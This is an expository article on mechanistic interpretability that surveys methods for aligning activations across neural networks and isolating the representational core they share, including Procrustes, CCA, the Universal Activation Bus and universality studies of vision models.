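# Extracting shared representational cores from neural networks for interpretability

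## What networks share and why one would isolate it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Two networks trained the same way usually perform about equally well but end up with very different weights. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) to predict the next symbol in sequences from a four-state random process. Each got 74.8% of its predictions right, and the best possible predictor would get 75%. But the cosine similarity between the networks' weights was near zero, about what one would expect from unrelated lists of numbers.

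Extracting a shared core means finding the part of the representation or computation that recurs across networks, up to a change of coordinates, and testing whether that part can still perform the networks' task after everything specific to one network is removed. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms by which networks generalize from their training examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for success in the field: someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

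### Activations, features and dictionaries

A network processes its input in stages called layers. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input. When a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Transformers also have a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Training starts from random weights, called the seed, so "two seeds" means two networks trained the same way from different starting weights.

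A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are fixed directions. The exact definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, or only properties that people can understand.

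Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but this causes little error if features are seldom active together.

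Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's form a dictionary of directions, usually many more than h has dimensions, and only a few of the coefficients f differ from zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Ideally a latent is active for one recognizable thing; Blackwell, in *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models*, gives mentions of code and legal terminology as examples. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from several layers or several models at once, with one set of latents for all of them.

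### Why behaviour does not fix the internals

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same on every input. The simplest case is a network of two linear layers, which computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ and W₁ with gW₁ preserves the output, because g⁻¹ and g cancel, but changes the hidden activation from W₁x to gW₁x. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one g over another.

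Nonlinear layers allow fewer weight changes that leave the output the same. If every neuron in a layer applies the same function, one can reorder the neurons along with their weights; ten neurons already have 3,628,800 orderings. With the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Attention, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text, compares positions using two matrices, the query and key matrices. Only their product affects the result, so one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them.

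The residual stream has no natural axes either. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If a random invertible map M is applied to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate has a new meaning. Many transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which in practice limits the choice to maps that preserve length (rotations and reflections), but there are still infinitely many of these. The values along any direction that no later computation reads can also be arbitrary, since they don't affect the output.

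Ignoring coordinates and asking only which inputs have similar activations does not, in general, get around the problem. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that each of the many weight settings for one function has its own hidden activations and therefore its own matrix of similarities between inputs.

Some theorems limit this freedom. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites a 1994 result by Fefferman for tanh networks, which gives conditions under which the function determines the architecture and the weights up to the standard symmetries. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) aims to determine exactly when two sets of weights define the same function for a single block of attention. A result in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) is closer to the present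 subject. Under certain nondegeneracy assumptions, models with equivalent behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. This is encouraging for the search for common structure, but it concerns only the last layer, and it assumes equivalent behaviour, whereas networks trained from different seeds disagree on some inputs even when their test accuracy is the same.

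### A worked example

Suppose two models each have a two-dimensional hidden state and output the same quantity s. Model A also carries a quantity u, and model B a quantity v, neither of which affects the output.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (s, u) | ((s+v)/√2, (s−v)/√2) |
| Output rule | first coordinate | sum of the coordinates, divided by √2 |
| Output | s | s |
| Core direction | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
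| Model-specific direction | (0, 1), carrying u | (1, −1)/√2, carrying v |

In network A, the first neuron holds s and the second holds u, but neither neuron in network B holds s alone. If s and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each of B's neurons has a correlation of about 0.71 with s, so a search for a match to A's first neuron finds only two mediocre ones.

An alignment map removes this difficulty by converting one model's activations into another's coordinates. If B's coordinates are h₁ and h₂, mapping them to (h₁+h₂)/√2 and (h₁−h₂)/√2 turns B's hidden state into (s, v). The two models' first coordinates then agree on every input, but their second coordinates do not, so s is the shared core and u and v are model-specific features.

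A separate test, ablation, shows whether the network's output depends on the core. It removes part of an activation while the network runs. A subspace is sufficient if keeping it alone preserves performance, and necessary if removing it destroys performance. The core in B is sufficient because keeping only its direction makes the hidden state (s/√2, s/√2), and the output is still s. It is also necessary because removing that direction makes the state (v/√2, −v/√2), and the output is zero whatever s was.

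### The exact case in control theory

For linear systems that evolve over time, engineers have had a full solution since the early 1960s. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, considered systems with an internal state x, an input w and an output y. When the rules do not change with time, they take the form

dx/dt = Fx + Gw, y = Hx.

Kalman asked how much of a system's internal structure an observer can recover from how its output responds to its input, if the system starts at rest. A part of the state is controllable if the input can affect it, and observable if the output depends on it. He showed that, in suitable coordinates, every such system splits into four parts, one for each combination of these two properties (the Kalman decomposition). The input-output behaviour depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. Removing the other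 three leaves the smallest system with that behaviour, now called a minimal realization. Any two minimal realizations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates. Replacing x by Tx turns F, G and H into TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹ and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

One of Kalman's examples is an electrical circuit with an inductor and a capacitor, matched so that the circuit has constant resistance. Its state has two variables, the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. The applied voltage changes half their sum, which has no effect on the current. Half their difference affects the current but does not respond to the voltage. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and the current follows the voltage, as in a resistor with no state. The split appears only after a change of coordinates, as in model B above, since neither flux nor charge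 is superfluous on its own.

Kalman noticed that Edward Moore had proved a similar theorem for finite automata, machines that step between a finite number of states, but wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear systems. Transformers are nonlinear. Schiffman, who bases his approach on the Kalman decomposition, says that it has no closed-form equivalent for transformers and applies the principle empirically instead. Without such a theorem, there is no guarantee that a transformer has a smallest equivalent that is unique up to coordinates, so a core extracted from one is a finding about particular models, layers and inputs.

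### Three meanings of "core"

No theorem defines a core, and the word is used for three different objects. The first is the set of directions in activation space along which several networks vary together after an alignment map puts them into common coordinates. The second is the set of dictionary entries that several models use. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* studies this kind in pairs of large vision models and reports that each pair typically shares a few hundred features, which reproduce 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. The third is the subspace that a task needs, as judged by the ablation test. Schiffman's Algorithmic Core Extraction searches for such a subspace in each network separately and then compares the results.

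These three objects can differ. Suppose u and v in the worked example were the same quantity, say the length of the input, which both models encode and neither uses. A search for recurring dimensions would return both dimensions of the hidden state, and a shared dictionary would probably have a latent for length. But the subspace the task needs would still be the single direction that carries s. So a claim that two networks share a core of a certain size means little unless we know which of the three objects was measured.

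### The universality hypothesis and the hoped-for gain

The idea that separately trained networks share something worth extracting is called universality. Olah and colleagues made it the last of three claims about neural networks, all of which they called deliberately speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at one orientation, which they had found in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. Later work found more matches between models. *Universality*, a set of course notes by Yao and Feucht (2024), describes Rosetta neurons, which are neurons in different vision models whose activations correlate over many inputs. Larger and better models have more of them. Researchers disagree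 about whether whole representations converge as models improve.

The evidence that language models share circuits is mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models all used a few localized attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) to write the relevant signal. In other model families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. This difference counts against universality if "the same circuit" means the same arrangement of parts. It counts less clearly against a shared subspace, since different components could write the same information. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott lists several senses in which two models might have the same circuit, including similar positions in the sequence of layers and similar internal structure. He notes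 that a head's layer is not arbitrary, unlike its number within that layer.

If universality holds even in part, interpreters would have less to study and might be able to reuse their findings. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, and they point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 connections to disentangle. A core of a few dimensions would be far easier to inspect, and researchers could try fitting an equation to it. A mechanism worked out in a small open model would also give them a hypothesis to test on a larger one, so they would not have to start the analysis again. Schiffman argues that studying any single network risks describing accidents of one training run. Mechanistic interpretability already relies on the assumption that generalization comes from shared computation, as Sharkey and colleagues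 observe, although they mean computation that one network reuses across many inputs. Reuse across networks is a further assumption, which can hold for one task and fail for another.

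## Putting several models' activations into common coordinates

The worked example gave formulas for both models, so the right alignment map was easy to find. For trained networks, researchers estimate the map from data. They run the models on the same inputs and store each model's activations as a matrix, with one row per input and one column per dimension. Then they fit a map that brings corresponding rows close together.

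### Matching the activations

Two models with the same architecture but different random seeds have corresponding layers, but models from different families can differ in depth and width. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, take activations halfway through each network, after block 14 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and block 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, take the final hidden state because they feed it to another model's output head, the matrix that turns a hidden state into a prediction of the next word or word fragment.

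For image models, each row is an image. For language models, a row is usually a position in a text, but positions don't always match across models because each model's tokenizer splits text into units, called tokens, in its own way. Kim and colleagues keep only the positions where a token ends in every model used to build their common coordinates, so that each row reflects the same text in all of them. When they add another model later, few positions are lost, since at least 99.83% of them are token ends in that model too. Gorbett and Jana match each token of one model to the token of the other that ends at the same character or at the next possible one. This keeps every token, but one model may have processed a few more letters than the other. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a procedure that lengthens each model's window of tokens until all the windows cover the same text.

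The text used to compare models or fit maps between them affects the result. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models align best on natural sentences. Alignment fell to 0.38 on lists of real words, 0.34 on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words and 0.31 on lists of nonsense words. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on generic text from Wikipedia and film reviews, then passed one model's mapped vectors to a classifier trained on another model's vectors. The classifier sorted news stories by topic with 71–86% accuracy, compared with 92–93% on vectors from the model it was trained on. When sorting questions by type, its accuracy was 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. They conclude that the map is largely independent of the task, but the larger drop on questions suggests fitting it on text similar to the text being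 studied.

### Centring, scaling and whitening

Before fitting, researchers usually subtract each model's mean activation, since a constant offset has nothing to do with how the model distinguishes inputs. Many also divide each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a few very large dimensions don't dominate the fit. Kim and colleagues add a third step, whitening, which makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives them roughly equal variance. Their full normalization is

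N(h) = W(h − μ)/σ, with W = V diag(1/√(λᵢ + ρλ̄)) Vᵀ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension, the columns of V are the principal directions of the standardized activations, λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction, and λ̄ is the average of the λᵢ. The constant ρ = 0.01 keeps directions with almost no variance from getting very large weights.

If two models' activations differ by any invertible linear map, then after exact whitening they differ only by a rotation or reflection. But whitening also gives low-variance directions, whether they carry information or noise, about as much weight as high-variance ones.

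### Three ways to fit the map

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two models on the same inputs. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection R that minimizes

‖XR − Y‖,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is an exact solution. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal, and the best R is UVᵀ. Procrustes treats the choice of axes as irrelevant but preserves all lengths and angles, so if one model stretches a direction that the other does not, the difference remains after alignment. It also requires equal widths, though one can pad the narrower model with zeros.

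Ridge regression allows more. It chooses a matrix W and a shift b to minimize

‖XW + b − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the last term discourages large weights. With centred data the shift is zero and W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. A linear map plus a shift is called affine. Such a map can stretch, mix and drop dimensions, and the two models can have different widths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use affine maps to carry sparse autoencoders between small and large models. Without the penalty, any invertible linear change to the source model's coordinates leaves the predictions the same. The target's coordinates still matter, because the error is measured in them, so the map from A to B can fit much better than the map from B to A.

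Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two models symmetrically. It finds the directions a and b for which

corr(Xa, Yb)

is highest, then the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It amounts to whitening both models and then taking a singular value decomposition of their cross-correlations. CCA ignores any invertible linear change in either model, and therefore also ignores how much of a model's variance a direction accounts for. Two networks can have a canonical correlation near 1 along a direction that hardly varies in either, and with few inputs and many dimensions CCA produces high correlations by chance.

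In the worked example, model A's state was (s, u) and model B's mixed s with v. Suppose all three quantities are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Procrustes from B to A recovers the earlier alignment map, up to the sign of v, and so pairs v with u even though they are unrelated. Regression from B to A returns (s, 0), which predicts s perfectly but explains none of the variance in u. The fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean, is then one half. CCA returns one correlation of 1 and one of 0. The regression and CCA results show directly that the models share a single dimension, whereas after Procrustes one still has to check each aligned axis for agreement.

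### Aligning many models to a common average

Fitting pairs becomes awkward with more than a few models. Twenty-one models form 210 pairs, and the separately fitted maps need not be consistent: going from A to B and then to C can give a different answer from going straight to C. Barycentric alignment avoids both problems by fitting every model to one common average. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, do this in four steps:

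1. Pad the narrower models with zeros until all have the same width.
2. Average the activation matrices to get a first template M.
3. Rotate each model's matrix onto M by Procrustes.
4. Average the rotated matrices to get a new M, and repeat from step 3 until M stops changing.

The procedure converges to a local minimum of the total squared distance between the models and the template. It gives each model a single rotation into the common space, which can also be applied to new inputs. Saha and colleagues restrict the maps to rotations and reflections because these preserve the distances between inputs within each model. Allowing the maps only to reorder neurons would be stricter still.

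They tested the alignment by retrieval, taking one model's aligned activation for each held-out input and checking whether the nearest activation in another model belonged to the same input. With 21 image classifiers and 5,000 images, retrieval succeeded for 64–87% of images, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance. With language models and 300 inputs, the range was 55–97%. Activations similar enough for retrieval could still differ a good deal, since the average correlation between models along a single aligned dimension was only about 0.35 to 0.58.

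Agreement also varies across inputs. Saha and colleagues scored each image by how closely its aligned activations clustered across models. Clear, typical examples of a category scored higher than cluttered or ambiguous images. Convolutional networks and transformers gave similar rankings, but untrained networks gave a largely unrelated one. A core estimated from typical images may therefore look more universal than one estimated from harder images.

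### How far a rotation goes between seeds

If two seeds differ mainly in their choice of axes, a tool built for one should work on the other after a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512-dimensional activations, and on a 104,448-parameter toy transformer that checks bracket sequences. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the others. On Pythia, the average FVE ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and from the third block on it was negative, meaning worse than guessing the mean. He then used one batch of activations to fit a single Procrustes rotation for each pair of seeds at each layer, and ran the same autoencoder on the rotated activations. The FVE rose to 0.85–0.99. In the toy, it came within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieves on its own seed. The 0.025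 figure appears in the paper's abstract without the qualification that it applies only to the toy.

The rotations look random. The squared distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2 trace(R), where d is the number of dimensions, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. A random rotation should therefore lie about √(2d) from the identity, which is 32 for d = 512. McCann measured 31.99 on average. The eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations, and the fitted rotations were hardly closer to a reordering of the axes than one would expect by chance. So knowing the axes of one seed doesn't help predict the axes of another, which is what we would expect from the symmetry argument in the previous section.

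But this does not establish that the seeds share nearly all their features. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations gave an FVE of 0.94–0.98 with the same autoencoder, so much of the recovery after rotation could come from aligning the activations' overall spread, even if individual features don't match. McCann's comparison of latents is more informative. He ran one autoencoder on two seeds and correlated each latent's strength between them across text positions. On Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01–0.08 before rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15–51% of latents had correlations above 0.5. Rotation therefore reduces the disagreement between seeds but leaves a sizeable part of it.

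When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, the autoencoders' dictionary directions matched closely even without rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 on Pythia. He interprets this as shared output directions with rotated inputs. The match is puzzling because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave even the best matches among 4,096 directions below about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random dictionary and kept much of it, in which case the match is not evidence about the networks.

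Steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, show when a tool transfers between models without a map. In the main toy experiment, McCann gave all seeds the same frozen input and output weights, so only their interiors could differ. A vector that shifts the model's count of open brackets worked equally well on other seeds, because the shared output weights fix the direction in which every seed writes the count. A vector that suppresses the "invalid sequence" signal needed about four times the dose, because the output weights only partly fix its direction. A third vector, for closing brackets, lay mostly in the interior. At a dose that had no effect on its own seed, it lowered another seed's accuracy by 0.18.

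The Pythia seeds share no weights, and none of three vectors (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers) transferred cleanly. Each changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed those of its own seed. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but on Pythia he measured KL divergence, which shows how much two probability distributions differ but not in which direction. The result is evidence that the vectors disrupted the other seeds, but it doesn't show whether they pushed them in the opposite direction. He recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on another model. This is plausible, but his steering experiments used unrotated vectors, and he lists the benefit of rotating them as a prediction in his summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026)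 instead projects behavioural directions from models of different widths into coordinates defined by common anchors.

### A shared space that new models can join

The Universal Activation Bus, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, connects each model to a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. An activation h from one model enters the space as z, and any connected model can read z as an activation ĥ in its own coordinates:

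z = Φ(A N(h)), ĥ = N⁻¹(B Ψ(z)).

N is the sending model's normalization, and A is its linear encoder. N⁻¹ undoes the receiving model's normalization, and B is that model's linear decoder. Φ and Ψ are two small nonlinear networks that all the models share. The parts specific to each model are therefore linear, but Φ and Ψ make the whole translation nonlinear. Four models need only four encoder-decoder pairs to translate in all twelve directions.

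Kim and colleagues trained the Bus on about 1.4 million matched positions from web pages, instructions, mathematics problems and code. The source models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. The models stayed frozen while the adapters and shared networks minimized the sum of three losses:

- The self-reconstruction loss penalizes errors when a model's activation goes into the shared space and back to the same model.
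- The cross-reconstruction loss penalizes errors when one model's activation is decoded as another model's activation for the same text.
- The contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.1, pulls together the states that different models produce for the same text and pushes them away from states for other texts in the batch.

Without the second and third losses, each model could use its own part of the shared space and still reconstruct itself well.

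To add a new model, Kim and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained. They estimate the new model's normalization and train only its encoder and decoder, using a self-reconstruction loss and a second loss that moves its z towards the average z of the four source models for the same text. The existing coordinates cannot change, so tools built on them keep working. They added OLMo-2-7B this way with 100,000 positions of unlabelled text, and 10,000 would have given almost the same retrieval accuracy.

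Retrieval among 3,600 positions succeeded 99.6–100% of the time on held-out text from the training sources, and 61–79% of the time on 3,600 new texts about nine topics and behaviours, such as science, refusal and toxicity. For the new texts, the right one was among the ten nearest in 80–91% of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the many similar texts within each topic, which is consistent with the right text usually being among the ten nearest.

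They also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from an activation. Probes trained on the shared states of all four source models, one per property, had an average AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model's own activations. The shared probes reached 0.959 on OLMo, which was not used to train them, although the probe for bias fell to 0.85. Some of these tests are easy. For toxicity, the positive examples are internet comments and the negative ones are news stories, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the source. Scores on the source models were lower, at 0.81–0.96, for sentiment and emotion, where the positive and negative examples come from the same dataset.

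Self-FVE measures how much of a model's normalized activation is preserved after mapping it into the shared space and back. It was 0.97–0.99 for the four source models, even when each was instead added after the original training, but only 0.73 for OLMo when added afterward and 0.77 when included from the start. The likely cause is OLMo's width. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, and whitening gives these nearly equal variance, so a 3,072-dimensional space can hold about 3,072/4,096 = 75% of the variance. The same arithmetic predicts 86% for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, and Kim and colleagues measured 83%. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference, since Falcon3-10B has more parameters than either model but keeps 97%. The lost variance also matters less than it seems because whitening inflates low-variance directions. Replacing OLMo's activation with its reconstruction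 raised the model's next-token prediction loss by only 0.043 nats.

The shared space has room for features that only one model uses, and keeping them lowers the Bus's self-reconstruction loss. A self-FVE of 97% therefore does not mean that the models share 97% of their content. The space provides common coordinates in which to look for a core, but separating shared from model-specific directions requires a further step.

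### When models do not align

Kim and colleagues screened candidate models by fitting a ridge map between each one and Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 positions. They kept a model if retrieval accuracy among 4,096 held-out positions exceeded 50%.

| Model | Retrieval | FVE, Llama to model | FVE, model to Llama | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 | kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.37 | kept |
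| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 | kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.38 | kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.06 | −0.10 | dropped |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.04 | −0.05 | dropped |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.18 | −0.03 | dropped |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.04 | dropped |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.30 | −1.33 | dropped |

The retained models scored above 90% and the excluded models scored below 5%, so none was close to the threshold. Using Qwen as the reference gave the same division. The Bus results apply only to compatible models, and more than half of the candidates in the table were incompatible. Even among the compatible models, a linear map explained less than half of the variance, so retrieval near 99% is a poor guide to how much two models have in common.

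Kim and colleagues do not establish why the candidates split so sharply. Gorbett and Jana's results suggest tokenizers as one possible reason. They mapped a source model's final hidden state to a second model's, used the second model's output head to pick the next token, and repeated this to generate text. They tested 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Among the 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.898 with the share of tokens that the two tokenizers placed identically. The pairs that produced good text matched on at least 67% of tokens, while those that failed matched on at most 24%. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced poor text regardless of the tokenizer.

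The direction of the mapping also affected accuracy. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% correctly by itself and 68% through Llama3-8B's output head. Llama answered 58% correctly by itself and 48% through Qwen's head. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the source model's ability limits accuracy, since a linear map cannot add knowledge that the source state lacks.

A model that fails one alignment test can pass another. Kim and colleagues dropped Apertus-8B, but Gorbett and Jana report a successful map from Mistral-Nemo to an Apertus model. The two studies used different reference models, layers and criteria, so compatibility is best treated as specific to each comparison.

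The same caution applies to depth. When Gorbett and Jana fitted their maps between Qwen and Llama at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the networks, accuracy was zero, rising only in the last one or two blocks. They infer that the models share an output format but not internal reasoning. However, their test sends a mid-layer state straight to the output head, skipping the layers that would normally process it, so it could fail even if the middle layers align well. Kim and colleagues instead inserted translated mid-layer states at the corresponding point of the receiving model and ran its remaining layers. The predicted next token then matched the receiving model's original prediction in 72–88% of cases, while the two original models' predictions matched in only 59–67%. They replaced only the state at the last position of each text, and the receiving model processed all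 earlier positions as usual. This is evidence of some mid-depth alignment in compatible models, but the test is weaker than running the upper layers entirely on another model's states.

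## Keeping the dimensions that recur across models

The simplest way to remove what is specific to one model is to score each dimension by how well other networks predict or reproduce it, then keep those with high scores. These methods differ mainly in which dimensions they score. Some fit new axes to all the models together, while others test each model's own axes one at a time.

### The shared response model

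Brain imaging faced this problem first. When several people watch the same film in a scanner, their brains respond in similar ways, but a voxel (the small cube of tissue that the scanner measures) in one brain has no exact partner in another. In 2015, Po-Hsuan Chen and colleagues proposed the shared response model for such data. It carries over to neural networks if one treats each network as a person and each activation dimension as a voxel. The model is

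Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ.

- Xᵢ holds the centred activations of model i, with one row per dimension and one column per input (the reverse of the layout in the previous section).
- S holds the shared responses, which are k numbers for each input and are the same for every model.
- Wᵢ contains the k directions in model i's activation space along which the shared responses appear. They have length one and are at right angles to each other.
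- Eᵢ is the remainder. It contains model i's own features as well as noise, and the equation does not separate the two.

Fitting minimizes the sum of ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖² over all models by alternating two steps. The first holds every Wᵢ fixed and sets S to its best value, the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ across models. The second holds S fixed and solves for each Wᵢ exactly, as a Procrustes-type problem. Barycentric alignment uses nearly the same loop, but here k is smaller than the models' widths, so part of each Xᵢ has to go into Eᵢ.

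The quality of the fit is a poor guide to choosing k, the number of shared dimensions. In the worked example, model A holds s and u, and model B holds a mixture of s and v, where s, u and v are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. With k = 1, the shared response model recovers s, and the total error is 2, the variance of u plus that of v. With k = 2, it adds a second shared response, (u + v)/2. The models share nothing along this dimension, but the error still falls to 1 because the average of two uncorrelated quantities is partly correlated with each of them.

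A better test is to hold out one model and predict its activations on new inputs, using shared responses estimated from the other models alone. The k with the lowest prediction error is then chosen. When A is predicted from B, the error is 1 with k = 1 and 2 with k = 2, because v is a worse guess for u than zero is.

The fit also favours dimensions with high variance. Averaging m models preserves the full variance of a shared quantity, but the average of m unrelated quantities has only 1/m of their variance. If the model-specific dimensions all vary about equally, they therefore displace a shared dimension only when their variance is more than m times as large. This threshold rises from twice the shared dimension's variance with two models to 20 times with 20 models, which is a good reason to use many models.

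### Matching single neurons

Researchers can also keep each network's own axes and look for counterparts in other networks, and much of the early work did this with neurons. The Rosetta neurons mentioned earlier come from a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues, who compared vision models, including classifiers and image generators. They paired neurons from different models when each was among the neurons most correlated with the other. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 networks trained from five random seeds. They correlated every pair of neurons across networks over 100 million tokens and compared the best matches with those from randomly rotated axes. Only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other seeds.

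The seeds may share more than 1–5% of what they represent. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and another network may represent all of them but distribute them differently over its neurons, so no single neuron matches. Several neurons in one network may also carry the same property, so the number of matched neurons can differ from the number of shared properties. The measured overlap also depends on the choice of axes, as McCann's rotations between Pythia seeds showed.

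### Principal components of vision networks

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) used each layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the layer's activations vary along them. Unlike neurons, principal components cannot duplicate one another. They first reduced each feature map to its maximum over the image, which removes information about position. They then computed each layer's components from 72,128 photographs and scored them on 872 others.

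To score a component, they tried to predict its value for each photograph from the activations of another network, using ridge regression. The predictors came from all the sampled layers of that network at once, so a component counts as shared if the other network has it at any depth. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on photographs left out of the fit, repeated this with every other network in the set, and took the median:

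universality(d) = median(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ).

A score near 1 means most of the other networks contain the dimension in linear form, and a score near 0 means most do not.

They also scored each dimension for its similarity to the brain. They used the same procedure but predicted the dimension from functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of the visual cortex of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs, then averaged the result over people. The 68 networks, in four sets, had nearly 239,000 dimensions in total. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after controlling for how much variance each component has relative to the others in its layer.

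| What varied within the set | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (trained ResNet-18) | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task (ResNet-50) | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Seed (untrained ResNet-18) | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions in the trained networks had universality scores near 0. A small group, found at every depth, scored near 1, and brain activity predicted these dimensions best. In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as people, food, animals and sports. Their similarity structure had a correlation of 0.37 with that of the photographs' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

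The result does not seem to depend on the choice of regression. Chen and Bonner's preprint, *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2024), describes a stricter version that predicts each dimension from only one dimension of the other network, and the pattern across dimensions was much the same.

The untrained networks also had dimensions that recurred in every network, because photographs have regularities, such as gradual changes in brightness, that random filters reliably pick up. These dimensions were much less similar to the brain than the universal dimensions of trained networks, and they were almost unrelated to the captions (0.05). Recurrence alone therefore does not show that networks learned something in common, so a study of shared dimensions should include untrained networks as a control.

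### Cutting a network to ten dimensions

Chen and Bonner then asked how much of a network's resemblance to the brain depends on its universal dimensions. They used representational similarity analysis. For each network and each person, they computed how much the responses to each pair of photographs differed, then correlated the network's list of differences with the person's. They chose each network's best layer on half the photographs and tested it on the other half.

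They repeated the test after reducing each network to its ten most universal dimensions, and again with only five. Similarity to the brain hardly fell, and in all three sets of trained networks it rose slightly. On this basis, they claim that reducing each network to fewer than ten dimensions has little effect on its similarity to the brain.

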